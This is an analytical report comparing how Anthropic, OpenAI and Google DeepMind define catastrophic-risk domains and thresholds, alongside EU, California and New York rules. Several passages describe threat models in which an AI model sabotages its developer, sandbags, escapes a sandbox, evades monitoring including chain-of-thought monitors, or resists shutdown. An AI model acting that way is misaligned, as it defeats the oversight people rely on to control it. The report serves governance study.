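Because the set of capabilities is minimal, a model that lacks any of them should be unable to follow the path to harm, so Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its thresholds. This reasoning doesn't cover paths that Google failed to foresee, and Google says it keeps looking for further domains.

Google covers both domains that OpenAI stopped tracking. Harmful manipulation is one of its three misuse domains, and nuclear weapons fall under another, CBRN. Google chooses domains by identifying where severe harm is most likely to come from, and it does not require the harm to be measurable, new or irremediable. That probably explains much of the difference, although Google may also judge manipulation to be more dangerous than OpenAI does.

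Google includes AI research because it worries that automated research, if badly managed, could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks, which would make several other paths to harm more likely.

Anthropic says less about how it chose its domains. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, covers only "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anthropic defines catastrophic harms as those on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without giving a figure in deaths or dollars. The resulting list is chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, with no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The policy gives no general criteria for prioritising risks, but it requires Anthropic to state in each Risk Report how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess.

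Anthropic is concerned about any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and it names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Of these, it tests only AI research for now, because faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly, the work suits the current strengths of AI systems, and it is "more tractable to assess" than work in other fields.

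A remark by Google helps explain why AI research might be easier to assess than weapons. With weapons, a developer has to allow for attackers who work harder than its own testers to get the most out of a model. But outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than a leading AI company does, so Google can treat its own rate of progress as evidence. Still, in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

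### Does measurability select the wrong domains?

A developer that tracks only the harms it can measure may neglect larger ones that lack good tests. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since OpenAI never suggested that they had become less dangerous. Anthropic's choice to test AI research ahead of robotics or weapons development is a milder case. The selection can also reinforce itself, because tracked domains attract specialists and money, which produce better tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and a newly recognised danger will rarely have either.

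The usual reply is that an unmeasurable threshold triggers nothing, because the company can keep saying its model hasn't crossed it when nobody can tell. Karnofsky similarly argued that phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance" in the early frameworks did little harm while models were failing easy tests, because a weak model was below the threshold on almost any reading. With stronger models, whether the threshold has been crossed can depend on how the phrase is read.

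Karnofsky's testing criteria are less demanding than OpenAI's. He asks only that the description of a capability be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that somebody could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for biological weapons might have the model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers would seldom need to run this expensive test, because cheaper proxy tasks could show that weaker models lack the capability.

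Persuasion meets these criteria. Karnofsky's proposed threshold is a dramatic rise in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured for example by how many people change their vote per dollar spent. He also sets a lower bar for damage than OpenAI does. His bar is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion, and he allows for harms to society that are hard to quantify. Fraud probably doesn't meet the criteria, because banks would respond to early incidents by improving their defences before losses grew too large. He also leaves out risks that a developer can remove quickly and cheaply, since these need no commitment in advance. A framework can therefore leave out a serious harm for reasons unrelated to measurement.

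Anthropic's experience with biology complicates both the objection and the reply. In February 2026 it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Even in this well-studied domain, the tests worked best for showing that weak models posed little risk.

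Anthropic put the stricter safeguards in place anyway, as a precaution. So a threshold that can't be measured can still trigger safeguards if the company is cautious by default. A developer could do the same for nuclear weapons by treating a strong model as past the threshold until government specialists with access to classified information concluded otherwise. Doing this for every poorly understood danger would be expensive, and it would restrict useful models because of harms they may be unable to cause. It also persuades few outsiders, as Anthropic found when its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

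Measurability is a good basis for deciding where a threshold can be set, but not for deciding which harms deserve work. OpenAI follows this distinction for nuclear weapons, a research category for which it is still trying to build the threat model and tests. It made no such commitment for persuasion, even though it had already been grading its models in that area.

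## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the domains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Only OpenAI and Google set thresholds for cyberattack, and only Anthropic and Google set one for misalignment. Google is the only one of the three with thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons and for manipulation.

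### The current versions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in early November the company was considering an update to preserve human control over frontier model development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help improve later ones. It is unclear whether Anthropic will add the wait to the policy.

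OpenAI's latest published framework is version 2, from April 2025. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 does not appear to be public yet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wants to replace the document because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

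Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It reviews the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

### The three lists side by side

The ASL-3 protections that the table lists for Anthropic include filters that screen requests and answers, checks on users who need exemptions from the filters, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Google grades security on a scale from the think tank RAND, where a higher level means protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against stronger attackers. Google's level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

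| Developer | Domain | What it includes | Who or what does the harm | Tiers | What crossing a tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons, and new ones that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams | Non-novel, novel | ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses for novel weapons |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | The model | One | An account of the risk and of monitoring in Risk Reports |
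| Anthropic | Automated R&D | AI research, for now | Outside users, thieves, insiders, the model | One | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, outside review of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Known threats, and new ones | Novices; experts; a model connected to laboratory equipment | High, Critical | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
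| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting flaws, and running whole attacks | Attackers; the model | High, Critical | As above, plus misalignment safeguards at High for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | AI that speeds up AI research | No attacker; capabilities outrun human oversight | High, Critical | High: security controls. Critical: a halt, as above |
| OpenAI | Five research categories | Long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons | Mostly the model | None | Further research, and possible changes to tests or safeguards |
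| Google | CBRN | All four kinds of weapon | People with low to medium resources | Tracked, critical | Critical: a safety case before release, security level 2+. Tracked: a risk assessment |
| Google | Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks | Attackers | Critical | A safety case before release, security level 2+ |
| Google | Harmful manipulation | Large changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | People who misuse the model | Critical, marked exploratory | A safety case before release, security level 2+ |
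| Google | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Stealth; faster or fully automated AI research | The model; people who steal or misuse it | Tracked for stealth, two critical levels for research | Critical: a safety case before release or high-risk internal use, security level 3 or 4. Tracked: periodic risk assessments |

The commitments in the last column vary in strength. Anthropic's entries are what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer past a threshold would make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. It does not promise to meet that standard alone, because it thinks that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

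Anthropic promises to delay its models in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a model past the automated R&D threshold but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.

At OpenAI and Google, as at Anthropic, the consequences of crossing a threshold depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a domain if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Google may treat a competitor's weaker protections as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk.

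### Why the same harm lands in different places

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons, but the current version covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not explain the change in its changelog. A model that gave substantial help to someone building a nuclear device would cross a threshold at Google. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a research category and would respond to such a model by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. The model would probably not cross any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic's automated R&D threshold mentions weapons development, but the company currently tests only AI research under it.

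Even for biological weapons, which all three cover, the companies define their tiers differently. Anthropic and OpenAI put help with known weapons on the lower tier and help with new ones on the higher. Google's tiers depend on the size of the harm, with "significant" harm at the tracked level and "severe" harm at the critical level. A model that made a well-known pathogen much easier to produce could be on the lower tier at Anthropic and OpenAI and on the top tier at Google.

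The baselines for uplift also differ. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. All three exclude recent models, so a model can cross a threshold even if several rivals already offer the same help. This is sensible, because otherwise each new model would look harmless compared with the last one.

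The most consequential omission from the threat models Anthropic must cover in every Risk Report is cyberattack by human users, although the company can add threat models. The policy covers hacking only indirectly. For a model past the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic recommends an argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument would have to cover harm by cyberattack, but a model could become an excellent hacker long before it reached the threshold.

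OpenAI and Google both list cyberattack as a domain but define it differently. Google's domain covers people who misuse a model, and Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. OpenAI's also covers harm the model itself might do to OpenAI. A model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might escape its sandbox or evade monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in this domain.

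The Hugging Face breach closely resembled the case OpenAI had described. But the company was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on a capability rating fail if the rating comes too late. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

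Google and OpenAI disagree less about manipulation than their lists of domains suggest. Google calls its threshold exploratory and recommends only level 2+ security because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point when it dropped the domain, while Google used that point only to justify modest safeguards.

The companies also differ in what triggers an argument about misalignment. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on its own and deceive. Because the threshold depends partly on use, the same model could be below it as a public chatbot and above it as a programmer inside an AI company. Google's trigger is a model's measured ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious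 loss of human control. OpenAI has no misalignment threshold. Its framework lists a safeguards report on misalignment as the potential response when a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, so a result in biology can lead to an argument about misalignment.

Anthropic's approach seems the best of the three for sabotage, because a model needs access as well as skill to sabotage its developer. But outsiders can't test whether a model is "highly relied on", which is a judgement about the company's own habits.

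The companies also set different first thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's High level is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a good engineering assistant. Anthropic's single threshold is much higher, and a company crosses it by either automating the work of its whole research staff or dramatically accelerating progress. Google treats acceleration and full automation as separate levels, with stronger security for full automation.

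### One model under three frameworks

Suppose that a company builds a model and makes four findings:

- People with a little biology training get much further towards producing a known pathogen with the model than without it.
- The model completes a simulated attack on a reasonably well-defended company network in three attempts out of ten.
- The company's AI research advances about 1.3 times as fast as it would without the model.
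- Staff use the model every day and give it access to the code that trains later models. It has a moderate ability to act alone and conceal what it is doing, but basic monitoring still catches it.

The table gives the likely classification if each company had built this model.

| Finding | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a known pathogen | Crosses the non-novel threshold | High | Tracked or critical, depending on the expected harm |
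| Some successful network attacks | No entry | Borderline High | Probably an alert, below the critical level |
| Research 1.3 times as fast | Below the threshold | Probably High | Probably an alert, below the critical level |
| Heavy internal use | Crosses the misalignment threshold | No threshold, but probably a misalignment report | Below the tracked level for stealth |

The biology row is the easiest. Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections in place, and OpenAI would need safeguards against misuse before release. Google would have to estimate the harm, because it requires a safety case only at the critical level. If its analysts expected only a few small attacks, Google could release the model after an ordinary risk assessment.

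The cyber result is harder to classify because the frameworks do not set a success rate. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once, which is a reason for OpenAI to rate the model High. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could ask for a deeper study before deciding.

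At Google, this result would probably trip an alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical one. Google would then assess how close the model was to the critical level and draw up a response. If the model was still far from that level, Google could raise the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the test was too easy, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether that was the reason or Google was just loosening its own standard.

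Research at 1.3 times the usual speed is well short of Anthropic's threshold, which requires doubling the normal rate of progress or replacing its research staff. It could easily count as High at OpenAI, which describes that level as an able assistant for every researcher. That description suggests a modest acceleration, since experiments also need computing power and assistants alone would not double the speed of research.

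Anthropic would therefore report two crossings, in biological weapons and misalignment. OpenAI would report two or three, in biology, self-improvement and perhaps cybersecurity. Google might report one. Because the totals can differ for the same model, comparing them reveals very little about which company has the more dangerous model.

The gap widens if the model improves only at hacking. If it became as capable a hacker as Astra, OpenAI would rate it Critical and could not continue development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Google would probably need a safety case before release. The model would cross no additional threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic could still restrict it at its own discretion, since the company handles many harms outside this policy and says that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

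### How the lists have changed since 2023

| Developer and version | Added | Merged, split or renamed | Dropped or demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, self-replication | | |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | AI research | | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint for more tests |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A further CBRN threshold, for help to state programmes | AI research splits into two levels | |
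| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Misalignment | The AI research levels merge into automated R&D | Radiological and nuclear weapons, the self-replication checkpoint |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | | New definitions for automated R&D and novel weapons | |
| OpenAI's first version, December 2023 | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | | |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as research categories | Autonomy splits into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories |
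| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D | | |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment | Biosecurity widens to CBRN | Autonomy |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | | |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked levels for CBRN and stealth | | |

Biological weapons have been on every list. Autonomy has been the least stable domain at all three companies. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model meeting its original threshold for self-replication would not need ASL-3 protections. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that its threat models for self-replication and long-range autonomy were not mature enough for a tracked category. The companies have mostly moved what remains of the domain into AI research and misalignment, where they can identify a more specific way for harm to happen.

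Anthropic was already writing an argument about misalignment risk before its policy made misalignment a separate domain. Under version 2 of the policy, once a model crossed the lower AI research threshold, Anthropic had to argue that misalignment risks were under control. On 10 February 2026 it published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it judged the model to be below that threshold. Version 3.0 gave misalignment its own threshold two weeks later.

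A domain's definition can change while the domain stays on the list. Anthropic added AI research in October 2024 and altered its threshold in four of the next seven versions. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling" meant the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

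A company invites suspicion when it redefines a threshold that its models are approaching. Anthropic's announcement four months later that it had met the revised threshold is partly reassuring. But METR, which had access to confidential data, thinks a warning may have come late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

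OpenAI has been more stable, with one revision in the public record since 2023, but that revision made larger changes. The 2025 revision also abolished the Low and Medium ratings, so readers cannot track the persuasion scores of OpenAI's models from 2024 to the present. Google has changed its list often, mostly by adding domains. To the companies' credit, readers can reconstruct most of these changes from the changelogs, but the changelogs do not make 2024 results comparable with 2026 ones.

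### The policies and the companies' own reports

Anthropic organises its Risk Reports by threat model, so readers can check directly whether the reports follow its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Autonomy threat model 1: Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The numbering implies at least one more autonomy threat model, presumably the section on automated R&D that METR reviewed. The policy has a misalignment threshold with almost the same name but no domain called autonomy. The inconsistency is small because a reader can match each section to its threshold, but someone searching both documents for "autonomy" would get the wrong idea of how Anthropic divides the risk.

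A more serious difficulty arose in November, when two Anthropic documents appeared to contradict each other on automated R&D. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told the US securities regulator the next day that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about progress Anthropic expects from future models.

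The policy allows this because Anthropic can meet the threshold through expected as well as observed acceleration. But other parts of the policy apply the same threshold to individual models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, the announcement alone does not require that review. METR's review of the August report shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its rules require, but the policy would be clearer with separate thresholds for models and the company's rate of progress.

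When OpenAI announces a rating, its labels match its framework. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical in cybersecurity, using a tier and a domain named in the 2025 text. But in its wider account of its safety work, published in November 2026, OpenAI described its protections by layer and by stage of release, not by domain. This suits protections such as sandboxing, which work the same way whether a model is trying to hack a server or copy itself. It also leaves unclear where the new safety cases fit in the framework, which provides for a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. OpenAI has not yet explained whether a safety case will replace those reports, combine them, or cover a whole model at once.

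## Domain lists in law and in other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a voluntary framework and a second one, written for regulators, with a different list of domains. The European Union, California and New York now have their own lists of risks that companies have to cover.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Signatories commit to a framework that explains how they keep these risks acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

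The Code requires every signatory to analyse four specified systemic risks. The wording below follows METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code.

- **CBRN:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
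- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

AI research automation falls under loss of control here instead of being a separate risk. Loss of control includes self-improvement and models that build other models on their own.

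Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. Candidates in METR's example include concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression, economic security and non-human welfare. The company chooses among these by asking whether the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities, how far the harm could spread, and whether anyone could undo it. It then explains in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk.

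This duty bears directly on the completeness premise because the company must search for missing domains and justify what it leaves out. The public results are limited so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a search that draws on the company's own research, outside experts and governments, and that ends with the same four categories.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a company with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must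 arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The cyber wording is narrower than the EU's. If a hacker uses a model to shut down a hospital network, choosing the targets and approving each step, and 60 patients die, the attack probably falls outside the definition because a person supervised the model throughout. If the hacker had only named the hospital and left the rest to the model, the attack would probably count. Most cyber threat models in the safety literature have a human attacker, and many of those attackers would do more than name a target. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled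 hacking without this restriction on human supervision.

The list does not include manipulation, but a billion-dollar fraud that a model committed on its own could qualify, because theft here includes theft by false pretences. A thousand separate million-dollar frauds probably would not, because no single incident would be large enough.

The law also excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion works like the baseline in an uplift test and resembles Google's comparison with a world without generative AI.

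California's threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher than California's. The law could therefore require a company to manage a risk that is too small for its voluntary framework to cover.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier text set the threshold at 100 people injured or about $1 billion in damage, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figure of 50 people and lists the same three harms.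 The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two definitions match.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and breaking its own framework counts as a violation. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little in the document they write for regulators and to keep more experimental commitments elsewhere.

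### Two lists in one company

The Frontier Governance Framework is both OpenAI's framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU Code. OpenAI fits the harms in California's law into the Code's four categories, placing autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, for example, under loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks three categories, and OpenAI uses it for what it considers the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

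The table compares the legal lists with the two frameworks at OpenAI and at Anthropic.

| Harm | EU Code | California and New York | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, legal | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Tiers | Threshold | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Research category | Named, no specific tier | No | Yes |
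| Cyberattack | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Tracked | Tiers | No | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Research categories | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Yes |
| AI research automation | Under loss of control | No | Tracked | Under loss of control | Threshold | Not named separately |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Dropped in 2025 | Named, no tiers | No | Yes |

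OpenAI's legal document and its voluntary one differ little on biological weapons and cyberattack. The legal document has three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels of the voluntary one. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier, like the High level, if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021.

The law lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the thresholds companies use mostly concern the first two. The upper tiers of the CBRN category leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's reason, which it has given before, is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. METR also excludes both from its example tier, because a radiological weapon would probably kill relatively few people and a model cannot supply nuclear material.

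OpenAI's legal document and its voluntary Preparedness Framework differ more on loss of control. In the legal document, a second-tier model handles complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A third-tier model outperforms the leading experts and can gain resources while people are trying to stop it. The Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for similar abilities, although OpenAI calls all of those in the legal document exploratory except the ones on self-improvement.

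Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks, and says it is still developing an approach for this one. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. That is partly right, since a propaganda campaign depends on coordinated accounts and distribution as well as persuasive text, and a test before release can examine only the text. But OpenAI rated its models on persuasion until 2025, so it could at least report a test. In its example, METR recommends that developers define a measurable tier for manipulation but does not supply one. The full framework behind OpenAI's public summary may contain more.

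### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* presents both of the company's domain lists. The voluntary policy has three domains, while the Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, all four types of CBRN weapon, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it introduced the compliance framework in December 2025 as its response to California's law. It probably added manipulation because of the EU Code, since California does not require it. A Commission spokesman said in April 2026 that Anthropic had committed to the Code (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*).

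Anthropic offers a great deal of evidence on cyberattack and much less on manipulation, two risks that only its legal list contains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access so that they could use the model to secure software. On manipulation, its public summary mentions a tiered system for evaluating models but doesn't describe the tiers or give any results.

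Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, gives some idea of which risks the company would choose for itself. It would require developers to test their models against four kinds of risk, which The Next Web lists as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic therefore wants the law to require cyber tests, even though its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. The proposal leaves out manipulation, which suggests that Anthropic covers that risk elsewhere mainly because the EU lists it.

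Google needs a second list less because its voluntary framework already includes all four of the EU's risks. The framework also requires a safety case for a model past the manipulation threshold, which on paper is a firmer commitment than the public summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic contain.

### Other developers and SaferAI's grades

Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, citing legal uncertainties, while OpenAI had already committed and Microsoft expected to sign, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties by other means.

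The widest comparison of voluntary frameworks comes from SaferAI, which has rated AI companies' risk management since 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

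Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains from among cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control. Google covers all four, while the others, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, omit at least one. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, partly because few companies explain their omissions.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | What the graders found about its list |
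|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | Gives some reasons for exclusions |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | States criteria, but not how excluded risks fail them |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | Gives some reasons for exclusions |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | States criteria as OpenAI does; publishes concrete threat scenarios |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | Covers all four domains |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | Gives little or no reason for exclusions |
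| Amazon | 18% | 11% | Suggests that red teams may find new risks |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | Publishes threat scenarios; removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | May test for "emerging risks" |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | Gives little or no reason for exclusions |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Gives little or no reason for exclusions |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Rejects nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks as too poorly studied |
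| Mistral | None | None | Promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but had not published one |
| Zhipu AI (China) | None | None | Made the same promise, but had not published one |

Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also found no public framework at three of the companies it compared.

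Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, scored above 10% for justifying what they leave out. Cohere did not, although it is one of the few to state a reason. It says that studies of these risks lack mature methods and clear threat models, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for moving nuclear weapons to its research list.

OpenAI scored 63% for covering known risks and Google scored 43%, even though Google covers more of the four domains. The graders credited OpenAI for dividing autonomy into "tracked subcategories" such as sandbagging and self-replication. In OpenAI's framework, these are research categories without thresholds, so the score probably overstates how much its list covers.

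The ranking deserves less weight than the findings on individual criteria. Meta finished a point ahead of Google because the graders scored only the wording of frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts other safety work, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment exists, not its quality, and that other graders might score the same passage differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

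A company can also break its commitments without losing points. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The graders left out Anthropic's compliance framework because they considered it less comprehensive than the policy, although it covered cyberattack, for which the policy had no threshold.

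## The biological and chemical weapons argument

Until May 2025, developers argued that their models could not give much help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI now argue instead that safeguards stop their strongest models from giving this help to people who would misuse it. For novel weapons, which nobody has made before, Anthropic still argues that its models cannot give much help, though with decreasing confidence.

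In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it gives this domain priority because a deliberate pandemic could do enormous damage, defences are harder to build than in cybersecurity, and an attack might come without early warning. It puts biology ahead of chemistry because it thinks an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Google's domain also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI leaves out because the key knowledge is classified.

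### Who gets the help, and compared with what

A threshold in this domain names a person, a harm and usually a baseline.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None in the policy; the open internet in tests |
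| Anthropic, novel (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | New weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known threats, and so more frequent attacks by terrorists | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if a model connected to laboratory equipment does all the work | New agents as dangerous as the worst known ones; for the automated case, also known agents under legal control | None stated |
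| Google, tracked | People with low to medium resources | "Significant" | A world without generative AI |
| Google, critical | People with low to medium resources | "Severe" | A world without generative AI |

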